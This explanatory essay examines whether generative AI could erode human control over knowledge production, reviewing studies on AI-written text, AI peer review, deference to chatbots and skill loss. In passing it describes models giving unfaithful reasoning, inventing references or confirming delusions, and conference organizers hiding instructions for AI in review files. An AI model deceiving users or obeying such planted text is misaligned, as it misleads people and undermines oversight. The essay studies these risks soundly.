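# Loss of human control over knowledge production through generative AI

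## What the argument claims

Some philosophers, economists and computer scientists worry that generative AI could lead humans to lose control over knowledge production. If people hand over the work of finding, checking and passing on knowledge to AI models, they may have less say over what their society accepts as known and what it does with that knowledge. Different authors have developed different parts of the argument, which together make five premises. Several of these could be true even if the others are false.

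### Models, agents and a guideline

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or code patterned on the examples in its training data. The best-known kind is the large language model, which underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Its core is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic units with an adjustable number, or weight, on each connection between them. In training, the network predicts the next fragment of a text, one algorithm measures the error, and another calculates how to adjust each weight to reduce it. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text, then train the model further to give answers that people find useful. The information the model uses to answer questions about subjects such as medicine or law is spread across the weights rather than entered by hand, and even the developers often cannot trace what an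 answer is based on.

An agent is a model inside a program that gives it a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code. The model writes the next step, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. An agent can therefore do more than answer a question about a drug, as a model alone can. It can look for the trials, download the data, run the statistics and write the report without anyone checking the steps in between. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) point to AI tutors, peer reviewers and scientists as signs that such systems are taking on the work of producing and vetting knowledge.

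Knowledge production is the process of posing a question, proposing and checking an answer, and then storing, teaching and using it. A clinical guideline on preventing strokes in older people with an irregular heartbeat is one example. A medical society chooses the question, such as whether a newer blood thinner prevents more strokes than an older one and how much bleeding it causes. Researchers propose answers by running trials. Reviewers search the literature, screen the abstracts, discard weak studies and pool the rest. A panel then grades the evidence and drafts a recommendation, which outside experts criticize. The society publishes the result, medical schools teach it, and hospital software shows it to doctors as a prompt. A doctor decides whether the recommendation fits a particular patient, who may be eighty, have bad kidneys and fall often. If harms are reported later, the panel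 may revisit the question.

The guideline is general knowledge, useful to everyone who treats the condition. Good treatment also needs context-specific knowledge, which here means the facts about this patient's kidneys and falls.

A model could do some of the work at every stage, and few people would object to some of this automation. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue that reviewers can automate retrieval and screening in a systematic review of a well-structured literature, because the understanding lies mainly in the synthesis. They want researchers to keep the final judgement on what the results mean.

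### Four powers

Control over this chain means the power to set its direction, check its results, correct them, and decide how people use them. People can lose part of any one of these four powers and keep the rest.

Suppose the guideline panel lets a model rank the questions worth asking and takes the top five. Its members can still check every trial and refuse to publish, but they have lost some of their power to direct. The loss would be hard to see from outside because, as Heidari and Mohseni point out, nobody can observe whether a person "chose" a question that an AI had ranked first.

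Now suppose the panel picks its own questions but accepts a pooled analysis that rests on code no member can read. The panel still directs the research but is less able to check it, although it can compare the result with an older review or watch what happens to patients. Checking does not require understanding, since clinical trials can show that a treatment works without showing why. Heidari and Mohseni give the examples of general anaesthesia, which doctors used for more than a century without a full account of its mechanism, and lithium, which they still prescribe without one. According to Heidari and Mohseni, this lack of understanding makes it harder to anticipate and correct what goes wrong.

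Correction can fail even where checking succeeds. A reviewer may find the error in the analysis only after the recommendation has passed into textbooks, hospital software and the training data of newer models, and a retraction in one journal will not reach most of those copies. The power over use can also be lost on its own. If an insurer pays only for what its software recommends, the doctor may have no choice at the bedside even if the panel has done everything right. In that case humans still hold the power, but it lies with the insurer.

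Partial loss means that people hold at least one of these powers more weakly than before, or over fewer results. Total loss would mean that no human could effectively exercise any of them.

All four are powers of a community, and a person can lose an ability that the community keeps. Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems*, describe a graduate student who has a language model draft a review article, refines the phrasing, submits it, and then struggles to defend its core argument. Her epistemic agency, meaning her ability to form, question and revise beliefs by her own reasoning, has shrunk. Her field has lost nothing as long as someone else can critically examine the article. The argument has to show how many such cases lead to a loss for the field, which requires more than collecting anecdotes.

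### Dependence on experts

People have long relied on claims they cannot check. An argument that treated all such reliance as a loss of control would be too broad, because it would apply to every visit to a doctor. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, began with beliefs of his own, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of the carburettor. He had no evidence for them and could not have gathered the evidence for all of them in one lifetime.

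Hardwig described a person A who has evidence for a proposition *p*, and a person B who has none but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe *p*. He argued that B's reasons are odd because they bear on A's competence and don't strengthen the case for *p*. Yet B can rationally believe *p* even if B is unable to conduct the inquiry, assess A's evidence, or even understand it. Hardwig accepted the uncomfortable consequence that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational. A patient who doubts her doctor can ask other doctors about him, but she then also relies on their opinion of him.

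Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's main example was a particle-physics article with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the teams then worked through more than two million pictures to isolate and measure 47 events. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the article was produced. Hardwig concluded that either people can know things without possessing the evidence, or the knower in such a case is the group. He leaned towards the group but left the choice to the reader.

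His account contains two safeguards. First, a sound chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. Second, a layperson may refuse to defer when she has grounds to think the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. The expert's peers can also test the arguments themselves.

### What would have to be different about models

Users may well treat a model as another expert. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) notes that these systems produce fluent assertions, which people may take into their reasoning much as they take testimony, without evaluating each one independently as they might a data point. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, sees this similarity as an opportunity and proposes the division of labour between laypeople and experts as a blueprint for using certain opaque AI systems. If relying on models threatens control where relying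 on experts did not, the two must differ in some way. Possible differences are scale, speed, the small number of suppliers, and the difficulty of questioning a model's reasons.

A careless cardiologist harms her own patients, whereas a fault in a widely used model can recur in every consultation that draws on it. As for speed, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that AI can generate plausible content orders of magnitude faster than people can reliably verify it. This is asserted rather than measured, though it is hard to dispute that generation is faster. The number of suppliers matters because it affects the value of a second opinion. Hardwig's patient gained something by asking several doctors, since their errors are at least partly independent. Two models with overlapping training data and similar objectives may make the same errors, a danger that Marchal and colleagues discuss as epistemic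 "monocultures". Still, a standard textbook also repeats its mistakes to every student who buys it, so these three differences enlarge a problem that already existed.

If there is a difference in kind, it lies in the reasons. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) starts from a view common among philosophers of science, that when scientists depend on what they cannot check, they rely on trust, in a demanding sense that applies only to agents who can take responsibility for what they do. Instruments fit this view as long as some trustworthy person understands how they work and answers for them. Koskinen argues that this arrangement fails for a network whose processing is too fast and complex for anyone to follow. In Hardwig's terms, the chain of appeals may no longer end with a person who has the evidence.

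Other philosophers deny that anything new has happened. *Of Opaque Oracles*, a reply to Koskinen, argues that scientists rely on AlphaFold2, an opaque program that predicts protein structures, without needing trust of this kind. *Living with Uncertainty* adds that some uncertainty about conclusions is inevitable even in research done entirely by humans, and defends the view that developers can answer for opaque systems. AlphaFold2 is a fair counterexample but a favourable one, because laboratories can compare a predicted structure with a measured one. Much of what a guideline panel might ask a language model can't be checked in this way.

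Human experts also reveal their failures when they hesitate, contradict themselves or depart from the methods of their field. Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that AI systems lack these markers. Chatbots complicate this claim because they hedge and give reasons whenever a user asks. But cross-examining an expert works because her answers tend to reveal how she reached her view, and Marchal and colleagues cite evidence that the reasoning current models print can be a plausible-sounding explanation for a predetermined output. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and denies that generative systems have any internal means of testing, withdrawing or defending claims. That is too strong for the research agents Marchal and colleagues describe, which compare findings across sources and backtrack when the findings conflict.

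Heidari and Mohseni argue that AI differs from earlier tools in how it affects people's understanding, rather than in the machine itself. When most people stopped doing some task in the past, the understanding behind it usually passed to specialists, toolmakers or teachers, whom others could question. AI can take over a task without leaving any human who understands it. Earlier tools also left people to judge the results, but AI can take over that judging too. The comparison with textbooks does not refute this version of the claim, because a textbook has a human author whom other people can argue with.

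### The five premises

With those distinctions in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Models do a growing share of the work of proposing, selecting and certifying claims.
2. People who rely on models check less, and become less able to check.
3. The shared stock of knowledge then depends on models for its growth and correction.
4. People come to hold results that they do not understand, or whose use others decide.
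5. In joint work between people and models, the human part stops making a difference to the result.

The conclusion is that people lose some or all of their control over how knowledge grows and what it is for, and that they end up collaborating with models in name only.

A growing share of machine work (premise 1) is not in itself a loss of control. The head of a laboratory delegates nearly everything and may still control the laboratory. Premise 2 contains two claims, that people do not check the work and that they no longer can. The second is more serious, because people who merely choose not to check still have the ability to do so. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) describes how people who stop checking might become unable to check. A model combines search, filtering, synthesis and explanation into one fluent answer. Users keep an illusion of understanding because an explanation is always there,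 but they lose the ability to audit the answer because its sources are hidden or missing.

Premise 3 extends the argument from individuals to communities. Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that people who accept reliably correct answers without understanding the reasons for them have less well-justified beliefs, and that across a whole society this leaves less understanding for anyone to draw on. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar formally model a different mechanism. In their model of how a community learns, the effort a person puts into her own case also adds a little to the community's general knowledge, and AI advice on the case replaces that effort.

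Premise 5 concerns the "copilot", a popular metaphor in which the human is the pilot and makes the critical decisions. *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* (2024) argues that users strongly tend to accept AI output without meaningfully adjusting it. A simple test for any joint project is to change or remove the human contribution and see whether the result changes.

Premise 1 and any one of premises 2, 3 and 4 are enough for partial loss, since each describes the weakening of at least one power. Total loss requires stronger versions of all five premises. The "growing share" must become practically everything, "less able" must become unable, and people must have no way left to learn about the world without the models. People can still check the models' output as long as hospitals run trials on real patients and someone can count the deaths. Evidence that reliance is growing does not establish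 any of these stronger claims.

The second half of premise 4 even counts against total loss. If a company decides how everyone else may use a result, most people have lost that power to the company, but some human beings still hold it.

The argument about knowledge is related to what some writers call gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence without an AI system seizing power. A hospital, for example, could still switch off its model at any time, but its staff might struggle to work without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the phrase "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, and classes these among malfunctions. It lists risks to human autonomy separately, as systemic risks, and the argument about knowledge is closer to those.

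The argument also does not depend on the models being bad at their work. In Hila's version, their reliability causes the harm by removing the incentive to understand. Kuhn and colleagues stress that generative AI does not compel people to hand over their reasoning, but makes doing so the easiest option. Heidari and Mohseni assume that AI is more accurate and less biased than human researchers, but they make no assumption about whether it acts on human values. They concede that if someone could verify that it did, one reason for keeping human checks would be weaker. This would not affect their other reasons, that understanding has value in itself and that a society should decide together what to pursue.

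## How models come to shape what counts as knowledge

Researchers mostly test premise 1, the growing share of machine work, by counting AI-written text, but a count alone cannot show how a model affects what people accept as knowledge. A model can do this by selecting, formulating or certifying. Selecting means choosing which sources an answer draws on. Formulating means framing questions, wording answers and proposing new claims. Certifying means judging which claims deserve belief, as peer reviewers and guideline panels do.

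### From a question to a finished report

Suppose a member of the guideline panel asks a research agent whether the newer blood thinner is safer than the older one for people over eighty. In the first step, retrieval, the agent turns her question into search queries. "Safer" could mean fewer bleeds, fewer deaths or fewer strokes, and the agent's choice of search terms favours one of these meanings before it reads any sources. Marchal and colleagues note that current models have limited access to information in proprietary or specialized systems, so the agent may have to use a free abstract instead of the full trial report.

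An AI agent's searches might return four hundred results, of which it opens twenty. Ranking software orders the results largely by how well each page matches the query, and a page that describes a badly run trial can still match closely. Human reviewers also discard most of what they find, but in a systematic review they write down their criteria in advance, and a critic can repeat the search.

The agent then compresses the twenty documents into a few pages of notes. One trial may have found fewer strokes and another more stomach bleeding among the oldest patients, and the model has to give each result some weight. If the agent logs its queries and the pages it opens, an outsider can retrace how it retrieved and ranked the documents. The weighing is harder to retrace because, according to Marchal and colleagues, how current models weigh and summarize conflicting sources remains largely opaque.

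Finally, the model writes the report. "Somewhat safer", "safer for most patients" and "no clear benefit in the frailest" could all be fair descriptions of the same results, but they would push the panel towards different recommendations. If the panel then uses a second model to grade the evidence, a model also certifies that evidence.

Search engines used to leave readers to open and judge several documents. *Beyond Tools* (Chen, 2025) describes how Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with search results, change this. People who rely on these summaries skip gathering sources, judging their credibility and forming an interpretation. An encyclopedia lets people skip those steps too, but editors and other readers have seen its entries, while a model may write a summary that only one person ever reads.

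### Epistemic agents

Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research call a system an epistemic AI agent if it can pursue knowledge-related goals without sustained human input and its actions change the information environment. A chatbot that answers one question about a drug hardly meets the first condition. The research agent meets it for about an hour, and meets the second once its report reaches the panel.

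Marchal and colleagues list nine roles that such agents could take on. As scientists, agents would design and run experiments and update a discipline's databases. As archivists, they would reorganize stored records and so affect what later generations can find and read. As educators, they would turn specialized knowledge into courses. The other roles are historian, journalist or forecaster, cultural creator, companion, influencer, and epistemologist, which would study the structure and limits of knowledge. The list is a forecast, and Marchal and colleagues say that people still lead these activities and that the outcome depends on how much autonomy the agents get. The evidence for premise 1 therefore has to come from elsewhere.

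### Measured shares of AI-written text

The broadest measurement comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which sampled 5.1 million web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive. It estimates that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. Detection software mislabels some human writing as AI text, so the paper corrects for this error, estimating its rate partly from crawls made before 2022, when hardly any page could contain AI text. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 a year in the two years before. Most of the growth came from sites that few others link to, such as those of hair salons and roofing contractors. The share was 11.6% on the few hundred most central domains, and it was lower on government and university sites than on commercial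 ones. A roofing contractor's advertisement has little bearing on knowledge production, so the 24% figure is a better measure of AI use on the web than of AI's influence on knowledge.

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 9% of American newspaper articles are at least partly AI-generated. The researchers ran 186,507 articles from the summer of 2025 through Pangram, a commercial detector, which labelled 5.2% of them AI-generated and 3.9% a mixture of human and AI text. Some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker, but a rival detector gave the same answer for 88% of a test sample. The share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Only seven of the 200 flagged articles that the researchers read disclosed the use of AI, so most readers would have had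 no reason to check them more carefully. The American figure may not hold elsewhere. Using a different detector, *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) found that models had rewritten or revised about 2.5% of items in three Turkish news outlets between 2023 and 2026.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimate that language models helped write 77% of biomedical papers published in 2025 and 89% of those published that December. They searched 1.19 million open-access papers for 379 words, such as "delves" and "potential", that became more common after chatbots arrived. For each word, they used the trend from 2018 to 2022 to project how many papers would have contained it without chatbots. They then divided the excess over that projection by the share of papers that would have lacked the word, which gives a minimum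 for the share that a model helped write. In December 2025, for example, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against a projected 33%, so the minimum was 0.17/0.67, or about 25%. The true share is higher if models did not put "these" into every abstract they helped write, so the researchers combined many words to get a closer estimate.

That 89% includes papers in which a model polished a few paragraphs. In excerpts of equal length, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of assistance in 68% of Discussion sections and 32% of Methods sections. In 2025 the share for whole papers was 37% in mainly English-speaking countries and 72% elsewhere, which suggests that many authors use models to improve their English. Some authors may also have picked up the chatbots' vocabulary, which would inflate the estimate. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026), which used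 a detector, reports AI-generated text in only 2.7% of 7,251 medical journal articles since January 2022. The longer period explains part of the difference, but a detector can also miss light editing that shows up in word counts across a million papers.

How much text a detector flags as AI-written also depends on its settings. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) allowed AI in position papers, which argue for a view, only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. The chairs of the position-paper track then checked the submissions with Pangram, which divides a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and flags each window separately. It flagged every window in 28.2% of the submissions, up from 8.2% in 2025. With windows of about 100 words, the 2026 figure fell to 2.2%, but at that setting Pangram also left at least one window unflagged in each of ten test papers that ChatGPT had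 generated. The chairs combined the scores with other evidence, such as the authors' own declarations, and rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, without review. They objected that AI-written text shifts the work of checking from authors to reviewers, who cannot know whether an author verified every line.

Some AI text appears before the research has begun. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) classifies 19.2% of 12,101 abstracts for publicly funded Japanese research projects in fiscal 2026 as AI-generated, compared with close to zero for 2022. These abstracts describe what a project will study, but a classifier based on wording cannot detect whether a model also suggested the research question.

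The most direct evidence on models selecting sources concerns sources that don't exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that four collections of papers had 146,932 invented references for 2025, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year. These were spread thinly over many papers rather than concentrated in a few fraudulent ones. Nobody can have read an article that doesn't exist, so a model probably supplied each of these references and the author did not check it.

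### Models as reviewers

Peer review affects what counts as knowledge more directly, because reviewers help decide which results other researchers build on. The workload makes automation tempting. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people.

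Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a classifier on human reviews from 2021 and model-written imitations, then applied it to reviews from later years. At the machine-learning conference ICLR, it classed 0.1% of sampled reviews as AI-generated in 2022, 7.3% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. At the journal *Nature Communications*, the 2025 figure was 12%, or 50 of 406 reviews. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that Pangram analyzed all 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 and classed 21% as AI-generated.

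These figures agree well, but another method gives a much lower one. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares two detectors on the reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers. Pangram's detector classed 24% of the reviews as AI-generated and 32% as human reviews refined by a model, while Sem-Detect classed 5% as AI-generated and 61% as refined. Both detected AI involvement in more than half of the reviews, but their results differ on how often a model wrote the review rather than polished one a reviewer had written, which is the important question for control over certification.

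*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports a randomized experiment at ICML 2026, a conference with over 24,000 papers. Some reviewers were banned from using models, while others were allowed limited help from them. The policy made almost no difference to scores or final decisions, possibly because reviewers use models for wording and make the judgements themselves. But the experiment could also have missed an effect of the models, because many reviewers broke the rules. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported a use that it prohibited, so the two groups may have worked in much the same way.

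Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that the organizers also hid text in the papers they sent out for review, instructing any AI that processed the file to include telltale phrases. Authors who submit to the conference also have to review other people's submissions. The organizers caught about 2% of them this way and rejected their papers. Far more admitted in the survey to using a model, but the hidden text could only catch reviewers who gave a model the file and left the phrases in. Models write a growing share of reviews, but nobody has yet shown how often they determine what a review recommends.

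### Epistemia

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc use "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation. Readers get an answer and feel that they know something without having done any of the judging. They distinguish this from automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendations too much. The idea of trusting a machine too much assumes that it could deserve some trust, but they argue that a language model cannot, because it is unable to test its own claims.

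Quattrociocchi and colleagues point out that a language model draws true and false continuations from the same probability distribution, and nothing in the procedure separates them. A larger model estimates the probabilities better and writes more fluently, but they argue that it still doesn't check anything against the world. They think search and other tools make a system more convincing without making it more knowledgeable.

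This is the weakest step in the argument. The premise may be true of the neural network alone, but it is false of many systems that people use in 2026. An agent can write code to pool the trial results, run it, and rewrite it if it gets an error. It can also write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In both cases a failed check changes what the agent writes next, however plausible the first attempt looked. The check takes place outside the network, but a statistician who uses a calculator also checks her work outside her head.

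The value of such a check depends on what it tests. Lean will accept a valid proof of a theorem that is not quite the one the mathematician meant, and code can run without errors while pooling the wrong outcome. Checking by search is weaker still, because the agent only compares texts with each other, so it will find agreement among three websites that copied the same press release. No program can settle some of the panel's questions, such as whether the patients in a trial are similar enough to those in ordinary clinics, so the worry about plausible language remains for those questions.

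Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that Epistemia persists even when every answer is accurate, because people still don't evaluate the answers themselves. This part of the idea concerns readers rather than how models work, so it would not be refuted even by a model that checked everything perfectly.

### Whether model output is knowledge

Some critics would say that none of these shares measures knowledge production, because models don't produce knowledge. Zhang Baoming (2026), a professor at Henan University, made this case in *知识生产不能旁落机器之手* ("Knowledge production must not fall into the hands of machines"), published in the Chinese newspaper *Guangming Daily*. Zhang borrows the historian Peter Burke's image of information as raw and knowledge as cooked. A model supplies candidates, which become knowledge only when people understand them, check them and fit them into what they already know.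 Zhang thinks that proposing candidates is by far the smaller part of the work. Similarly, a scientist who sees something new through a microscope still has to explain it.

He adds two conditions. People must be able to trace how a claim was established, as a schoolchild could in principle trace the claim that the Earth goes round the Sun from her textbook back to Copernicus and Kepler. Someone must also be accountable for the claim. An AI-written diagnosis may be highly accurate, but a doctor has to sign it and stake her reputation on it, because nobody can hold a model to account. Some philosophers reach a similar conclusion by considering what belief is. Marchal and colleagues cite Freiman and Miller, and Fricker, for the view that AI systems do not have justified beliefs or communicative intentions in the way humans do. If knowledge requires justified belief, a model would then have no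 knowledge to pass on.

Zhang's own examples are less convincing. He cites an experiment in which a generative model failed to produce original hypotheses in a computer-assisted genetics laboratory, but that result may not hold for later systems. He also mentions a farmer in Anhui province who followed an AI's plan for killing weeds and lost his whole crop. Zhang takes this to show that models lack a farmer's practical judgement. But the case is also a problem for his view, because the advice destroyed the crop without ever becoming knowledge in his sense.

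Marchal and colleagues reply to the philosophers that what matters for ethics and safety is how an AI agent affects people and other agents, whatever goes on inside it. They add that, on some theories of knowledge, a system that reliably tracks the truth can give justified answers without understanding them. Another contributor to the *Guangming Daily* debate, whom Zhang quotes, accepts that AI may not understand the world as people do, but says it is already making people reconsider what is worth studying and what can become knowledge.

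The functional reply is stronger on the question of control. If people stop checking, Zhang can say that what circulates is no longer knowledge, but hospital software will still display it. Proposing candidates also matters more than he allows, because a panel can only approve a recommendation that has been put before it. And he leaves the checking to people, although the figures on peer review suggest that models have begun to do some of it. Still, the reply does not show that people have lost control. Printing presses also changed what people believed, and an effect on belief weakens control only if people become less able to direct, check or correct the results.

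Each side concedes something to the other. Marchal and colleagues accept that philosophers still dispute whether an AI agent can reflect on and question its own beliefs, and they chose a definition that does not depend on the answer. Zhang accepts that models extend people's ability to process information, but he warns that they may make human thinking more uniform, which would itself be an effect on belief. His safeguard is the doctor's signature, which only works if the doctor reads the diagnosis and could tell if it were wrong.

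## What reliance on models does to individual judgement

Premise 2 is that people who rely on models check less and gradually lose the ability to recognize mistakes. If this is true, it undermines the safeguard of a doctor's signature. There is much better evidence that people check less than that they lose this ability.

### Three kinds of handing over

Suppose a statistician on the guideline panel asks a model to write the code that pools the trial results. She then recalculates two of the trials by hand, compares the pooled figure with an older review, and discovers that the code counted nosebleeds as major bleeding. She has handed over the coding, but she still judges whether the work is good, and this practice maintains her skill at judging it.

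Someone who accepts faulty code from a model because it ran without errors has handed over their judgement, even if they still have the skill to find the mistake. After ten years of working this way, they may have lost that skill and miss the mistake even when they check the code carefully.

*When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* argues that once models do most of the producing, people are left with judging the output. Much of this judging has no right answer. A summary of a trial may contain no factual errors and still leave out the result that matters most to frail patients. People tend to settle for output with no obvious faults, so on this argument the danger grows as models improve and such faults become rarer.

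### Accepting wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, similarly distinguish "cognitive offloading", using a tool to help one's own reasoning, from "cognitive surrender", adopting its answer without evaluating it. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total, using seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

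Participants could consult a chatbot inside the survey. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation. In the first experiment, with 359 participants, those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% of the puzzles when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles and followed 79.8% of the wrong answers it gave them.

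The 79.8% figure overstates how gullible participants were. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own, and participants without it got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so some of those who appeared to follow the chatbot would have given the same answer alone. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, about 14 percentage points, is a better measure of the harm the chatbot did.

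Shaw and Nave also infer surrender from the answer alone, so their data cannot distinguish a participant who copied the wrong answer from one who read the explanation, thought about it and found it convincing. Their confidence results are harder to explain away. Participants with the chatbot were 77.0% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65.3% for those without it, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Those who happened to receive wrong advice on more puzzles were not reliably less confident.

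The third experiment tested whether people become more careful when they have a reason to. Some participants earned 20 cents and a chance in a lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, against 20.0% in the control group. But they also solved more puzzles without the chatbot, 64.2% against 42.4%. When the chatbot was wrong, they solved 45.5%, so bad advice still lowered their score by about 19 percentage points, compared with about 12 in the control group. The comparison is rough because each participant faced only one puzzle without the chatbot, but money and feedback clearly did not stop bad advice from lowering accuracy.

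Deferring to a source that is usually right can be sensible, as Hardwig argued about experts and Shaw and Nave accept about AI. Participants had no warning that this chatbot would be wrong half the time, and deferring to a reliable one would have raised their scores. So the experiments are good evidence that many people let a chatbot judge for them, at least on puzzles with little at stake. They were not designed to test whether using the chatbot makes people worse at solving puzzles later.

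### Learning with a model

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested programmers' skill directly. They recruited 52 programmers who had used Python for at least a year but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and could search the web. Half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding errors in code, reading it, and understanding the concepts behind it.

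In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who used an AI assistant scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point test than those who didn't. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, and Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports averages of 50% and 67%, although 4.15 points is closer to 15% of the total. The assistant did not save a statistically significant amount of time. The gap in scores was largest on finding errors, the skill people most need for checking a model's code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to practice, because the median programmer without the assistant ran into three errors and had to fix them, while the median programmer with it ran into one.

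The programmers who had the assistant used it in very different ways. Seven asked it only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors, and they averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. Four had it write all the code and averaged 39%. Another four kept asking it to check or repair their code, and they were the slowest group and had the lowest average, 24%. Two had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%. Like the statistician, those two handed over most of the task but still judged the result themselves. But two people are very weak evidence, and since participants chose how to use the assistant, the keener programmers may have chosen better ways to use it.

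*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes a field experiment that assigned nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students to different tools. Some practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and others with a version instructed to give hints and withhold the solution. Grades on the practice problems rose by 48% with the ordinary chatbot and by 127% with the version that gave hints. In an exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than students who had never had one. The hints largely prevented this harm. Neither group's advantage in practice carried over to the exam, so practice grades were a poor guide to what the students had learned.

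Other trials have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several of them, including a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants. Access to an assistant raised their scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant generate text lost their gains once they had to work without it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, assistance improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance, mostly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. Across these trials, the results fairly consistently show that people who use a model for explanations learn about as much as they otherwise would, and sometimes more, while people who use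 it for answers learn less.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025), a much-publicized study of essay writing, adds little evidence on whether relying on models does lasting harm. It used EEG to record the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine, or with neither, and found the weakest connectivity between brain regions in the ChatGPT group. People who do less of a task should show less of the brain activity that goes with it, so this result is not in itself evidence of damage, though some readers took it that way. Evidence of lasting harm would have to come from the final session, in which people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, but only 18 participants took part.

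### Losing a skill

Most of these participants were learning something, and learning less is different from losing an existing skill. There is much less evidence that experts lose skills they already have.

The best-known case comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced software to highlight suspected polyps during colonoscopies. They counted only colonoscopies that doctors performed without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the centres introduced the software and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. Shaw and Nave cite this study as evidence that repeated deference to AI can erode a doctor's unaided performance.

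That may be right, but nobody assigned the software at random, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. The doctors might still have had the skill but paid less attention when the software was off. To distinguish this from lost skill, a researcher would have to check whether the detection rate recovered after a few weeks without the software. The study is also only indirect evidence about chatbots, because the software recognizes images and generates nothing. Still, it is a stronger reason for concern about lost skills than any of the laboratory experiments, because these were trained doctors doing their ordinary work, and a fall of six percentage points means missed growths.

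### Beliefs, values and actions in real conversations

People ask models about much more than puzzles and quizzes. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. It calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Transcripts rarely reveal a person's real values, so the study mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. For example, the potential for distorted beliefs is severe if Claude confirms a delusion or invents information. The potential for distorted values is severe if a user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude, and the potential for distorted actions is severe if she leaves many decisions in different areas of life to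 it.

A Claude model rated the conversations on a four-level scale from none to severe. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but one level can be the difference between moderate and severe, so the rates are approximate. It rated 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, as having severe potential for distorted beliefs. Severe potential for distorted values or actions was rarer, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those about health and wellness, and less than 1% of those about software development.

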